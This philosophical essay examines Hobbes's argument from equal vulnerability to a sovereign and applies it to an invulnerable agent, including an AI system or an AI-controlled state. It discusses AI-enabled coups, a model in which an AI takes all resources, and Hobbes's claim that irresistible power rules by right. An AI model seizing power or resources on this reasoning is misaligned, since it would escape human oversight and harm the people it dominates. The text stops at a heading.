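# Hobbes on natural equality, and what follows if one agent is invulnerable

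## How Hobbes argues from equal vulnerability to a sovereign

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people living without a government have reason to set up a sovereign over themselves, because they are so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest. What follows if one agent is too strong for any coalition of the others to threaten? The question now arises for artificial intelligence because some researchers think an AI system, or a company or state controlling one, could become that strong.

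Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could seize a state, points out that even dictators today depend on other people to keep power, and raises the prospect of an AI workforce loyal only to a few leaders. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, considers whether very fast AI progress would give one state unrivalled dominance. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations. James Fearon, however, contends in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, will leave states as exposed to one another's nuclear weapons as before.

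Hobbes lived through the breakdown that led to the English Civil War and came to believe that almost any government was better than civil war, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes. He set out his argument for a sovereign in *De Cive* (1642) and revised it in *Leviathan* (1651). Both books begin from the state of nature, the condition of people who have no common power over them. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, points out that people are in this state whenever they lack a commonwealth, whether they have not yet formed one or have just destroyed one. Hobbes's examples include civil war and the standing hostility between kings.

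Natural equality was a radical premise in 1640s England. Richard Overton used it to argue for broader rights for the people, and Robert Filmer denied it to protect kings. Hobbes accepted it but used it to argue for obedience. He claimed that freedom and equality make people wretched, and that they should obey whoever can end that condition.

### The equality claim

Hobbes argues that people are naturally equal at the start of chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. He admits that some are plainly stronger in body or quicker in mind, but he thinks the overall difference is too small for anyone to claim a benefit that another may not claim as well. As for bodily strength, he writes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by "secret machination" or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

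In *De Cive* 1.3, Hobbes argues for natural equality from the vulnerability of the human body. The body is brittle, he says, and when it perishes, all its strength and wisdom perish with it. He counts people as equals if they can do equal things to one another. The greatest of these is killing, which nearly everyone can do.

This kind of equality works as a threshold. A man could be five times as strong as his neighbour and still count as his equal, provided that the neighbour can kill him in his sleep. Hoekstra infers that natural inequalities do not settle into a stable hierarchy, because the stronger remain highly vulnerable to the weaker. Hobbes therefore needs everyone to be vulnerable, but he doesn't need people to be much alike in any other way.

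The claim has parts that can fail separately. Killing by stealth requires one person and a time when the victim is unguarded. The killer need not be strong or trust anybody, so this part of the claim depends entirely on facts about the victim, who has to sleep, eats what other people cook and cannot watch everyone at once.

Killing by coalition takes other people, and Hobbes names their motive when he describes them as sharing the danger. The more menacing the strong man becomes, the more people share it. But they also have to act together, and Hobbes himself gives reason to doubt that they will. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he says that people who each follow their own judgement "do not help, but hinder one another", so that a very few who agree can subdue them. Nor does any fixed number make a coalition big enough. People must measure it against the enemy they fear, and it suffices once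 the enemy no longer sees odds good enough to tempt him to attack. On Hobbes's own account, then, the claim that the weak can kill the strong by coalition is less secure than the claim that they can do so by stealth.

Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind than in strength. Prudence, he says, is only experience, which people gain equally in equal time if they apply themselves equally to the same things. He sets science aside, since few people have it and only in few matters. He also argues, half-jokingly, that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of a fair distribution. This is poor proof that people are equally clever, but it does show that hardly anyone will defer to another's cleverness, which may be enough to start quarrels. The argument about prudence assumes that equal time gives equal experience, so it would not apply to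 an agent that gathered a thousand years of experience in one year.

### From equality to war

Hobbes argues that people who are roughly equal in ability have equal hope of getting what they want. If two people want the same field and cannot both have it, neither gives way, because each thinks he can get it. They become enemies and try to destroy or subdue each other. Without rough equality the quarrel need not start, since a man who knows he will lose has no hope to act on.

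However, people defer to someone stronger only if they know he is stronger. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes observes that in the state of nature people discover who is more powerful only by fighting. Someone who is stronger but has not yet shown it gets no deference. So people might still attack an unbeatable agent if they believe it can be beaten.

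Distrust makes conflict worse. Anyone who plants, builds or holds good land must expect others to join forces and take his harvest, and perhaps his life or liberty. The invader is then in the same danger from the next comer. Hobbes concludes that the most reasonable way for a person to be safe is "anticipation", which means striking first to master everyone he can, by force or trickery, "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him".

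Because people are equal enough that anyone can kill anyone, even the feeble are worth fearing. Equality also keeps every conqueror within reach of the rest, so nobody becomes safe enough that Hobbes would let him stop conquering. An invulnerable agent would already be that safe, and would have no defensive reason to attack anyone.

An invulnerable agent might still have reasons to attack. Hobbes lists three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes people invade for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. Only diffidence depends on the attacker's being at risk. Hobbes also notes that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires, which forces even those who would be content with modest holdings to expand to survive. *De Cive* 1.4 attributes the aggression of such people to vainglory and a false estimate of their own strength,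 but an invulnerable agent's estimate would be correct.

The danger also gives each person what Hobbes calls the right of nature, a liberty to use one's own power to preserve oneself by whatever means one judges fit. Other people have no duty to stand aside. *De Cive* derives this right in articles 1.7 to 1.10. Everyone shuns death by a natural impulse, as a stone moves downward, so self-defence is not against reason. A right to preserve oneself is useless without a right to the necessary means. The person in danger has to be the judge of which means are necessary, because if a neighbour may judge his peril, then he, as the neighbour's natural equal, may judge the neighbour's judgement in turn. Since almost anything might seem necessary to somebody, everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies.

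In that derivation, people are equal in that nobody has authority over anybody else's reasoning, not in their ability to kill. Being invulnerable does not obviously make an agent a better judge of the danger other people are in.

Hobbes returns to the ability to kill in the next article, 1.11. He says that a right to all things does its holder almost no good, because he can call anything his and still not enjoy it while a neighbour with equal right and "equall power" claims the same thing. Equal power matters here as well as equal right, because if everyone kept the equal right but one of them had a power the rest could not match, the right to all things would do that one a great deal of good.

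The result is war, which Hobbes defines as any period in which people are known to be ready to fight, even when they are not fighting. Industry, farming, shipping and letters all fail because no one can count on keeping what they produce. Hobbes argues in *De Cive* 1.13 that victory cannot end this war, "in regard of the equality of those that strive", because the victor remains in so much danger that it would be a miracle if even the strongest man died old. An invulnerable agent challenges this step of the argument most, because if someone can win and stay the winner, the war can end without anybody's agreement.

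Philosophers often model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each of two neighbours. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each does better by attacking (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both attack and get 1 instead of 3. The dilemma exists only because both are vulnerable and so lose by fighting. If one neighbour could not be harmed, it would get 4 from attacking whatever the other did. War would then give it more than peace, so it would have no reason to seek a way out.

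Hoekstra thinks the model is useful but too simple. If the same people met repeatedly, they might learn to cooperate by treating others as others had treated them, and then they would not need a sovereign. He replies on Hobbes's behalf that such habits develop only when early meetings are low-risk. In the state of nature, people may have to kill or be killed at their first meeting, and killing the other person makes the survivor safer. He also warns against reducing Hobbes's account to a single motive, since the timid, the greedy and the proud enter the war for different reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still disagree about whether the underlying cause of the conflict is shortsightedness, a situation that traps even rational people, or unruly passion.

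### From war to a sovereign

Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life incline people towards peace, and they can work out its terms by reason. Hobbes calls these terms laws of nature, general rules that forbid a person to do what would destroy his own life or the means of preserving it. A law binds him either to act or to refrain, whereas a right leaves him free to do either.

The first law tells everyone to seek peace as far as he has hope of it, and allows him all the advantages of war where he has none. By the second, a person should be willing, when others are willing too, to lay down the right to all things and to keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Nobody has to disarm alone, because that would be to offer himself as prey. The third, in *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, is that people perform the covenants they have made, and injustice is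 simply the failure to do so. (A later law, which Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, discusses, tells people to acknowledge one another as equals for the sake of peace, even if they are not.)

Under the second law, an ordinary person gives up a liberty that was nearly worthless to him, since everyone else had it too, and gets a safety he could not win by fighting. Almost anybody should take that bargain. But an invulnerable agent would be giving up a valuable liberty for a safety it already has.

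Even equals need a way to enforce their bargain. Hobbes uses "covenant" for an agreement in which at least one party is to perform later and the other has to trust him. In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant of mutual trust, because whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". Words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people fear some coercive power, and Hobbes adds that we cannot suppose such a power in a condition "where all men are equall". Equality therefore also explains why no enforcer exists already, since people would not have to create one if someone stood far enough above the rest.

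People create a sovereign by covenanting with each other. In Hobbes's formula, each person tells every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to a certain man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. The majority chooses the man or assembly. Anyone who dissents must accept the choice or stay in the condition of war, where the rest may destroy him without injustice. Hobbes calls a ruler who comes to power this way a sovereign by institution. People's obedience gives this sovereign a lasting superiority in power that no one has by nature. The sovereign can then use their combined strength to frighten each of them into keeping his word.

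It is fair to ask how people who cannot trust covenants could make the one that creates a sovereign. The problem is less serious if Hoekstra is right that Hobbes writes mainly for readers who already have a government, and wants to scare them into keeping it.

The sovereign promises nothing. Hobbes argues that he could not covenant with the whole multitude, because until it has a sovereign it is not one person and so cannot be a party to a covenant. Separate covenants with each subject would be void once he ruled, since whatever he did would count as done in the name of the subject who complained. Besides, if a subject alleged a breach and the sovereign denied it, there would be no judge between them, and they would again have to settle the dispute by force. So the sovereign cannot break the covenant or treat his subjects unjustly in Hobbes's strict sense, though he can still act wickedly.

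Unlike Hobbes's sovereign by institution, an invulnerable agent would not owe its position to anyone's promise. The sovereign by institution is a man whom a cook could poison, or an assembly of such men, and his power depends on his subjects' obedience. Without it, he would have only his own bodily strength. Their obligation to him ends when he can no longer protect them, and they may resist even him if he comes to kill them. Hobbes also accounts for rulers whom no one appointed, either by conquest, in which the defeated promise obedience in return for their lives, or by irresistible power, which he thinks carries a right to rule by itself.

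### What an invulnerable agent would have to be

Suppose four people have a strength of 2 each, and the side with more total strength wins. An agent of strength 5 beats any two of them (total 4) but loses to any three (total 6). An agent of strength 7 beats any three and loses only to all four together (total 8). An agent of strength 9 beats even all four together.

Only a coalition of all four others can defeat the agent of strength 7, so it needs to buy off or frighten just one of them. Five coalitions can defeat the agent of strength 5 (any of the four trios, or the whole group), so it must buy off or frighten two people. Both agents are much stronger than any single rival, but neither is safe. In general, an agent is safe only if it is stronger than all the others combined, and the strength required rises with every person who might join them.

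Adding strengths assumes that allies fight well together, but Hobbes doubted that people without a common command do. If disorder wastes a quarter of their joint strength, the four have an effective strength of 6, and the agent of strength 7 is safe, but only while they stay disorganised.

Some models exclude coalitions. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) adapts an economy in which the stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without any loss to itself, and the weak are assumed to be unable to combine. One AI enters with nothing. In the only equilibrium, it takes all the resources, or as much as it wants if it wants less. To do this, it must be stronger than each individual human, so a strength of 2.1 would be enough among the four people above. Hobbes's weakest man has no recourse in this economy because he can neither join with others nor kill the stronger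 agent in secret.

Suppose an agent has 100 rivals, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing it by stealth in a given year. Each rival alone poses little threat, but the agent survives the year only if all of them fail, and the probability of that is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. It has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting two years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five. These figures illustrate why Hobbes thought long survival would be a miracle. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, the agent would have to reduce each rival's yearly chance of killing it to about one in 28,000.

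The agent's strength affects that calculation only so far as it secures better guards. The result does depend on whether the rivals' chances of success are independent. If a single bodyguard foils either every plot in a year or none, the agent's probability of surviving the year may be as high as 99 per cent.

An invulnerable agent must therefore be safe from both force and stealth. An agent of strength 9 is still as mortal as anyone in *Leviathan* if a hundred patient poisoners surround it, and so is an agent that no assassin can reach but four neighbours can overpower. For Hobbes's argument, an agent is invulnerable if no coalition of others can threaten its survival or its control, by force or by stealth. The definition includes control because a state, a company or an AI system might continue to exist after others had taken away its power to act. "Unrivalled dominance" is a weaker condition,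 which the agent of strength 7 already meets. Read strictly, the definition requires a zero probability of losing survival or control, which perhaps nothing achieves, but a probability too small to affect what the agent does would serve as well.

Invulnerability is also different from self-sufficiency. A self-sufficient agent loses nothing it values if others stop cooperating with it. A hermit with a good garden may be self-sufficient even though any passer-by can kill him. A ruler in an impregnable castle may be invulnerable but still depend on the villagers for music, wine and conversation. The dictators in Forethought's report are neither self-sufficient nor invulnerable, since they need soldiers and officials to stay in power and those soldiers can turn on them. An AI workforce might remove both their dependence on these people and the danger of revolt, or only one of the two.

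The difference matters because fear and need are separate reasons to leave other people in peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) base their proposal on need. They model humans and AI systems with conflicting goals as being in a prisoner's dilemma under present law, where each side does best to disable or destroy the other. They argue that giving AI systems rights to contract, hold property and sue would make long-run trade worth more to both sides than a fight. They acknowledge that this assumes each side has something to offer. That assumption would fail for a self-sufficient AI, but a merely invulnerable one might go on trading.

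Hobbes doubted that need alone would hold an invulnerable agent to its terms. In *De Cive* 1.2 he allows that mutual help improves life a good deal, but he thinks people get the same benefits better by ruling others than by associating with them. "If all fear were removed", he writes, they would be drawn more greedily to dominion than to society.

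## Hobbes's own answer: a power no one can resist rules by right

Hobbes considered an agent with nothing to fear when he asked by what right God rules people who never agreed to obey him, and why God may make the innocent suffer. To answer, he first imagined a person in the state of nature who was stronger than everyone else put together. He concluded that this person would have ruled the rest by right, without anybody's consent.

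### The man whom nobody could resist

In *De Cive* 15.5, Hobbes says that every right over other people comes either from contract or from nature. He traces the natural right to rule back to the right to all things, which included a right to rule everyone else that was "as ancient as nature it selfe". People gave up this right only because they feared one another, since equals who all insisted on it would fight until they had destroyed themselves. But if one man had been so powerful that "all of them with joyned forces could not have resisted him", he would have had no cause to give it up and would have kept his dominion, or right to rule, over all the others.

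Hobbes repeats the argument in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*. He says God's right to rule rests on his irresistible power, not on his having created people, as if they owed him obedience out of gratitude. To explain how such a right can come from nature, Hobbes thinks he need only find a case in which nobody ever takes it away. Ordinary people could not get dominion by force, so for safety they laid the right aside and chose a sovereign. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule and defend both himself and them "according to his own discretion".

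Hobbes had already stated the conclusion in *The Elements of Law*, circulated in manuscript in 1640, where he wrote that "irresistible might in the state of nature is right". *De Cive* 1.14 has almost the same line as a corollary. Both passages concern fairly ordinary people, such as a conqueror with his captive, a healthy man with a sick one, or an adult with a child, whereas the man in 15.5 is irresistible to everyone at once. The stronger party in the earlier passages is irresistible only to the person in his hands, and perhaps only for now, which is why Hobbes advises him to secure the weak before they grow strong.

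Irresistible power also requires more than invulnerability. Suppose a man lives in a castle that no army can storm and no poisoner can enter, but he cannot fight outside its walls. No one can harm him, but nearby villagers can resist him by staying out of range. According to *De Cive*, people give up the right to rule because they are afraid. The man in the castle isn't afraid, so he has no reason to give it up, but the right is no use to him because he cannot gain dominion by force. Under Hobbes's answer, only an agent that can subdue everyone as well as withstand everyone can rule effectively.

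Hobbes does not mention stealth in 15.5, but ten articles later, when explaining why people should swear only by God, he describes a man who would be safe from it. An oath calls down punishment from someone who knows whether the swearer has kept his word and can punish him, however powerful the swearer is. If there were a man from whom his subjects could not hide their malice, and whom no human power could resist, people would not need oaths, because he would punish anyone who broke a plain promise. Hobbes evidently thinks no such man exists. In *The Elements of Law* he says that it is pointless to swear even by very great men, because all sorts of accidents may let a person escape their punishment.

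### Hobbes's argument with such a man in it

In the earlier example, four people have a strength of 2 each and the agent has a strength of 9. If the agent can also see every plot and reach everyone, the four are still one another's equals, so they still need a common power to keep them in awe.

The invulnerable agent does not covenant, because he already has the safety that other people gain by laying down their right to all things. The others need not create a sovereign, because the agent could already be one, with the power to frighten each of them into keeping promises to the rest.

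If the irresistible man does rule, he rules by the right he always had. In chapter 28 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes takes a similar view of the ordinary sovereign's right to punish. Subjects strengthen the sovereign to use that right by laying down their own, but they do not give it to him. So the covenant mainly gives an ordinary sovereign strength, which the irresistible man already has.

Hobbes says only that such a man would have had no reason not to rule, so the man might still take no interest in the others. In *De Cive* 15.14, Hobbes criticises philosophers who imagined an idle God. People would have no reason to love or fear such a God, he says, and "he will be to them as though he were not at all". An irresistible man who ignored the four would likewise leave them where they started, and they would have to set up a sovereign of their own. But even with all their strength behind him, that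 sovereign would have a strength of only 8 against the other man's 9, and he would govern only until the stronger man chose to interfere.

### A liberty to command

People usually think that if someone has a right to rule them, they have a duty to obey. Hobbes means something much thinner. Byron (2021), in *Hobbes on Submission to God*, sets out the idea formally. One person has dominion over another if he is at liberty to do anything at all to the other, and if he is at liberty to do something, he does no wrong by doing it. Write D(x,y) for "x has dominion over y", L(x,a,y) for "x is at liberty to do a to y", and W(x,a,y) for "x wrongs y by doing a". Then, for every act a:

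D(x,y) implies L(x,a,y), and L(x,a,y) implies not-W(x,a,y).

Neither step includes anything that y must do. In the state of nature, the irresistible man does the farmer no wrong by taking his harvest, but the farmer is also at liberty to hide it first. Similarly, if two people see a coin in the road, each may pick it up and neither has to step aside. If one of them is irresistible, he will always get the coin, though he has no more right to it than anyone else.

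Hobbes applies this to the story of Job, who was innocent and asked why God had afflicted him. God answers by pointing to his own power, asking where Job was when he laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes concludes that the right to afflict people does not depend on their having sinned. He adds that animals fall sick and die although they cannot sin. By the same reasoning, nobody could accuse a man with irresistible power of injustice, whatever he did.

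Hobbes distinguishes this right from actually reigning. God's power extends to stones and animals, but Hobbes thinks we can call them subjects of his kingdom only as a metaphor. A ruler reigns by words, promising rewards to those who obey and threatening those who don't, so his subjects must be able to understand the words and recognise them as his. An atheist can understand a threat, but he does not believe that any threat comes from God. Hobbes therefore counts atheists, and those who believe in a God who takes no care of human affairs, as God's enemies and not his subjects, although God still has dominion over them.

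Likewise, a man who merely dragged people about like furniture would have power over them and, on Hobbes's view, the right to use it, but he would have no subjects.

### Whether the others have to obey

In *De Cive* 15.7, Hobbes says that the weak are obliged to obey "by reason of their weaknesse". He cannot derive this obligation from a contract, because God and humanity made none in the natural kingdom. He describes two kinds of natural obligation. In the first, physical obstacles take away a thing's liberty, and in this sense the heavens and the earth obey their creator. In the second, hope or fear takes it away, so that a weaker person who despairs of resisting "cannot but yeeld to the stronger". He supports the claim that the obligation comes from weakness with the case of two omnipotent beings, neither of whom would have to obey the other.

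We normally expect an obligation to hold a person even when he could profit by breaking it, but this one depends on his chance of resisting successfully. Suppose obedience is worth 2 to the farmer, successful resistance 4 and failed resistance 0. If he has no chance of success, he does better to obey, since 2 is more than 0. If his chance rises above one half, resistance is worth more than 2 on average, so fear no longer gives him a reason to yield and his obligation vanishes. Against an irresistible ruler his chance never improves, so the obligation never lapses, but it forbids only resistance that would have failed anyway.

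Byron thinks that Hobbes had given up this view by the time he wrote *Leviathan*. Neither the English nor the Latin version contains the argument of 15.7. On Byron's reconstruction, a person has a legal obligation to do something only if someone he has submitted to has commanded it. Submission is voluntary and includes a promise to obey. God's omnipotence gives him the right to command everyone, but those who have not submitted to him have no obligation to treat his commands as laws. Byron compares this to a sovereign ordering a subject to give up his life. The sovereign has the right to give the order, but the subject has no duty to comply, because he cannot have promised to do so.

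Hobbes might have left the argument out for brevity or to avoid offence, so the omission alone is weak evidence. But other passages in *Leviathan* support Byron. In chapter 21, Hobbes says that every obligation a person has arises from some act of his own, and being weak is not an act. In chapter 26, he defines a law as a command to someone who already has an obligation to obey the person giving it. On that definition, a stranger cannot make laws for people just by giving them orders, however powerful he is.

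Martinich, in *The Laws of Nature are the Laws of God in Leviathan*, disagrees. He holds that the laws of nature bind people simply because God, a natural sovereign with irresistible power, makes them known through reason. On his view, covenants are a second source of obligation. He thinks having two sources does not make the word "obligation" ambiguous, any more than "wealth" is ambiguous because some people inherit it and others work for it.

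Martinich is arguing against John Deigh, who thinks that Hobbes's laws of nature are theorems about self-preservation and not really laws. They disagree about the end of chapter 15, where Hobbes says that people improperly call these dictates of reason "laws". He then adds that they are properly laws if we consider them as delivered in the word of God, who commands all things by right. Deigh stresses the "if". Martinich replies that one can put all sorts of true statements in that form. He also thinks that Hobbes is criticising how other people speak, and would hardly accuse himself of misusing one of his own technical terms.

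If Martinich is right, an irresistible man who proclaimed his commands might bind the others as God does. Even then, his commands could be anything he liked, while God's laws of nature tell people to keep their covenants and make peace, which each person's own reason already recommends for his safety. Byron's reading seems the better guide to a human ruler, because Hobbes insists that people become obligated to one another through their own acts.

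Either way, the weak have excellent reasons to do as the irresistible man tells them, and Byron agrees that it would be irrational to choose to be the enemy of an omnipotent being. The disagreement is about whether resistance is unjust. On Byron's reading, someone who resists an irresistible man is foolish and will probably die, but he does nothing unjust. He is simply an enemy, and the stronger party may treat him as one. *De Cive* 14.19 likewise says that God punishes atheists by the right of war, as one enemy punishes another, and not as a king punishes a subject who has broken the law.

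### How a conqueror differs

The irresistible man differs from a conqueror, though both rule people who never chose them. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes insists that a conqueror, whom he calls a sovereign by acquisition, gets his dominion from the promise the defeated make in return for their lives, not from his victory. A captive who has made no such promise, and whom the victor keeps in chains, has no obligation to him. Hobbes says the captive may break his chains and even kill his master without injustice.

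A conqueror has reason to want the promise, because he is as mortal as his captives, has to sleep, and cannot keep a whole country in chains. If the defeated have promised to obey, he can let them go back to work with some hope that they will not murder him. An irresistible man could let them go without any promise.

The defeated make their promise out of fear, but Hobbes thinks it still binds them. In *The Elements of Law* he discusses a man who saves his life by promising a thief a hundred pounds the next day. The man must pay, unless a civil law forbids it. If fear cancelled promises, Hobbes argues, enemies could never make peace, and no captor would release a prisoner to fetch his ransom. So if the four people promised to obey the irresistible man in return for their lives, Hobbes would consider them bound by that promise.

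Byron doubts that submission to God can take the form of a covenant. A covenant is meant to transfer a right, and in an ordinary commonwealth that transfer puts the sovereign far above his subjects. But God is already above everyone by right before anyone submits. Byron therefore suggests that people submit to God by acknowledging his rule over the world, either explicitly or through prayer, worship or an oath. Unlike belief, these acts are voluntary, and Byron takes them to include a promise of obedience.

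The four could presumably submit to the irresistible man in a similar way, for example by paying him homage. This would take away their right to resist him without adding to his rights over them. The farmer who hid his harvest did no wrong before submitting, but if he hid it afterwards he would be breaking his word. On Byron's reading, then, the irresistible man cannot put the others under an obligation by force alone. It also takes some act of their own, even if they act out of fear of him.

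The irresistible man may not care whether others worship him. Hobbes explains in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature* why human rulers like to be worshipped. When people see others worship a man, they suppose he is powerful and become readier to obey him, which does make him more powerful. God gains no power this way, and the irresistible man would gain little, since he can already overcome everyone.

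### What grounds the right of someone in no danger

Hobbes's answer has its own difficulty. In *De Cive* 1.14, he says that our right to protect ourselves as we see fit "proceeded from our danger, and our danger from our equality". A few lines later he says that irresistible power gives a right to rule. But nobody is equal to an irresistible man, so nobody endangers him. If the right to protect oneself comes from danger, he should have less of it than anyone.

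The conqueror in 1.14 is safe from his captive today, but he may rule him because the captive, if released, could recover his strength and attack. The man in 15.5 can't appeal to a future danger, because the others could not defeat him even together. Hobbes instead justifies this man's rule on the ground that he was never in danger and so never had a reason to give up his right.

The trouble arises because Hobbes derives the right to all things from what people need to preserve themselves. *Necessities, Natural Rights and Sovereignty in Leviathan* treats a sentence from chapter 15 as typical of how Hobbes uses necessity. In it, Hobbes writes that everyone tries, by right and by necessity of nature, to get what is necessary for his conservation. An irresistible man might need bread, and would then have a right to it, but he would not need to rule his neighbours to survive. In the same passage,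 Hobbes blames anyone who fights over superfluous things for the war that follows, and most of what an irresistible man took from others would be superfluous to his survival.

Hobbes could reply that each person is the judge of what he needs. But in a note to *De Cive* 1.10, he adds that someone who claims to need a thing for his preservation without believing it may be breaking the law of nature. A man who knew that nobody could hurt him could not honestly say that he had to enslave the village to stay alive.

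Hobbes does better to reply that natural liberty does not depend on danger. On this view, a person has it when no law forbids him to act and he has made no promise. Danger explains why equals trade away a liberty they already have. This fits chapter 31, where Hobbes looks only for a case in which nobody takes the right away. He also needs this reply for his argument about God. In both *De Cive* and *Leviathan* he refuses to ascribe appetite or desire to God, since to desire something is to lack it. God's right to rule therefore cannot rest on what he needs to survive.

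So Hobbes can keep his conclusion, but the right is very modest. It is only the absence of any obligation to leave others alone, and a tiger has no such obligation either. If the irresistible man rules by right in this sense, nobody can justly complain of him, but that gives the others no reason to think he ought to be in charge. Hobbes's contemporary John Bramhall thought that power could not justify even this limited right.

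In Hobbes's system the man might still have obligations, because someone stronger than every other human being is still weaker than God. On Martinich's reading, the laws of nature would bind him as God's commands. He would owe the others equity and mercy, and if he failed in these duties he would have to fear God's punishment, though no human being could punish him. On Byron's reading, he would have these obligations only if he had acknowledged God. If we leave God out of the argument, the laws of nature are only advice about how to stay alive, and a man whom nobody can threaten would have to do very little to follow it.

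### Protection and rebellion

Hobbes mentions protection both times he describes the irresistible man, but he does not make the man's right to rule depend on protecting the others. In *De Cive*, the man keeps his dominion because of the excess of power "whereby he could have preserved both himselfe and them". "Could have" requires only that he be able to protect them. Hobbes also goes on to give God the right to afflict people who have done nothing wrong, so God's right does not depend on looking after them.

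Martinich draws a related contrast between God and human kings in a 2018 chapter, *Natural Sovereignty and Omnipotence in Hobbes's Leviathan*. God is a natural sovereign because he is omnipotent, not because he is good or created the world, and his power gives him the right to rule whether or not he uses it for anyone's benefit. Human kings need power to protect their subjects, and Martinich adds that they could do this only if they had properties like God's.

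An ordinary subject's obligation ends when the sovereign's protection does, and the same should apply to the four if they submitted to the irresistible man for safety. If he then lost interest and let them murder one another, their obligation would end, but his right would not, because he never got it from them. They would be free to resist him again, though they could not succeed. Under the argument from weakness in *De Cive* 15.7, however, they would have to go on obeying him, because neglecting them would not make him any weaker.

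Hobbes relies on self-interest as well as duty to make sovereigns govern well. At the end of *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature* he describes "natural punishments", the harms that bad conduct naturally causes. Intemperance leads to disease, rashness to accidents, injustice to violence from enemies, pride to ruin, and cowardice to oppression. The list ends with two political examples: "negligent government of princes, with rebellion; and rebellion, with slaughter". An ordinary sovereign has made no promise to his subjects, but he can see what happens to kings who neglect theirs, and this gives him a selfish reason to take some care.

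The irresistible man might still die from drinking too much. But neglect and injustice harm a ruler only through what other people do in response, and other people can do nothing to him. If his subjects rebelled, he would defeat them, so Hobbes's final warning, that rebellion ends in slaughter, would apply to them even more strongly than to ordinary subjects. Fear of civil war, which gives both ruler and subjects a reason to behave in an ordinary commonwealth, would restrain only the subjects here.

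## The objection that force gives no right to rule

John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry, argued with Hobbes about free will when both men were living in Paris in the 1640s. Hobbes held that earlier causes make every choice necessary. Bramhall objected that God would then be unjust, because he would be punishing people for acts he had made unavoidable. Hobbes answered by appealing to God's power, and the two disputed in print for years whether power can make an act just.

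### Bramhall against Hobbes

In his first written answer, *Of Liberty and Necessity* (in *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury, Volume 04 (of 11)*), Hobbes concedes that a man acts unjustly if he openly commands something, secretly prevents it and then punishes the failure. But he refuses to judge God by this standard, because "power irresistible justifies all actions", no matter who has it. He adds that lesser power does not justify them, and that only God has irresistible power.

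Bramhall had told a story about the Stoic philosopher Zeno, who taught that everything happens by necessity. When Zeno's servant stole something and pleaded that necessity had compelled him, Zeno replied that the same necessity compelled him to beat the servant. Bramhall later pointed out that Hobbes's rule could not justify Zeno, because the servant might have grabbed the staff and beaten Zeno instead. The rule would justify only a master whose staff no servant could take.

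Bramhall thought that even God's right to rule needed a better justification than power. He wrote that "justice measures and regulates power". In his view God's will is always just because God can will only what is just, not because his willing a thing makes it just. Otherwise, he said, the eternal law would be a "Lesbian rule", a strip of soft lead that builders bent to fit the stone they were measuring. A builder could not use such a rule to find out whether a stone was crooked. Likewise, if whatever an irresistible man does is just, his neighbours learn nothing about how he will treat them from hearing that he is just.

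Bramhall also argued that a right to punish requires both a law and a fact. For example, the law may be that thieves ought to be punished, and the fact that this man is a thief. If the man stole nothing, no one has a right to punish him, however strong the executioner is.

Hobbes printed these objections with his replies in *The Questions concerning Liberty, Necessity, and Chance* (*The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, Volume 5). He replied that he had not said God punishes one person more than another because God's power is irresistible, only that when God does so, the power "is enough to make it not unjust". He also complained that Bramhall made him seem to approve of anything people were strong enough to get away with. He wrote that only absolutely irresistible power puts someone above all law, and that "this power can be no other than the power divine".

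Bramhall's *Castigations of Mr. Hobbes His Last Animadversions* (1657) accuses Hobbes of forgetting his own books, citing *De Cive* 6.18, which gives every sovereign a power limited only by the strength of the commonwealth. This is not quite the contradiction Bramhall wanted, because Hobbes thinks it is the subjects' covenant, not their weakness, that makes it impossible for an ordinary sovereign to treat them unjustly. *De Cive* 1.14 would have been better evidence, because there Hobbes derives a human victor's right over his captive from irresistible might.

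Hobbes cannot answer the objection by saying that only God has such power, because he wrote "in whomsoever it be found" and imagined a man who had it. If no such man ever exists, the claim about him has no use, but it could still be false.

Hobbes has a better defence if he claims only that the use of force is "not unjust". He says in *Of Liberty and Necessity* that where there is no law, no killing can be unjust, and he compares such killing to killing a dangerous animal. Bramhall asks what could make it right to hurt an innocent person. Hobbes can reply that he never said it was right, only that no law or promise made it a wrong.

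This reply gives power a much smaller role, because where there is no law, a weak man who kills his neighbour does nothing unjust either. It is then unclear why Hobbes said that less power does not justify. Perhaps he meant that weaker people always end up under somebody's law, since fear drives them to make covenants, while the irresistible man never had to make one. His power would then explain how he has kept a liberty that other people gave up, but "justifies" is far too strong a word for that.

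Being "not unjust" does not protect an irresistible man from other complaints. Bramhall quotes Hobbes as allowing that, if sinners had to live for ever in extreme misery, a person might perhaps accuse God of "little tenderness", though not of injustice. Villagers who lived under an irresistible man could likewise call him cruel, and nothing in Hobbes's account of right would show that they were mistaken.

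### Whether an irresistible agent can bind itself

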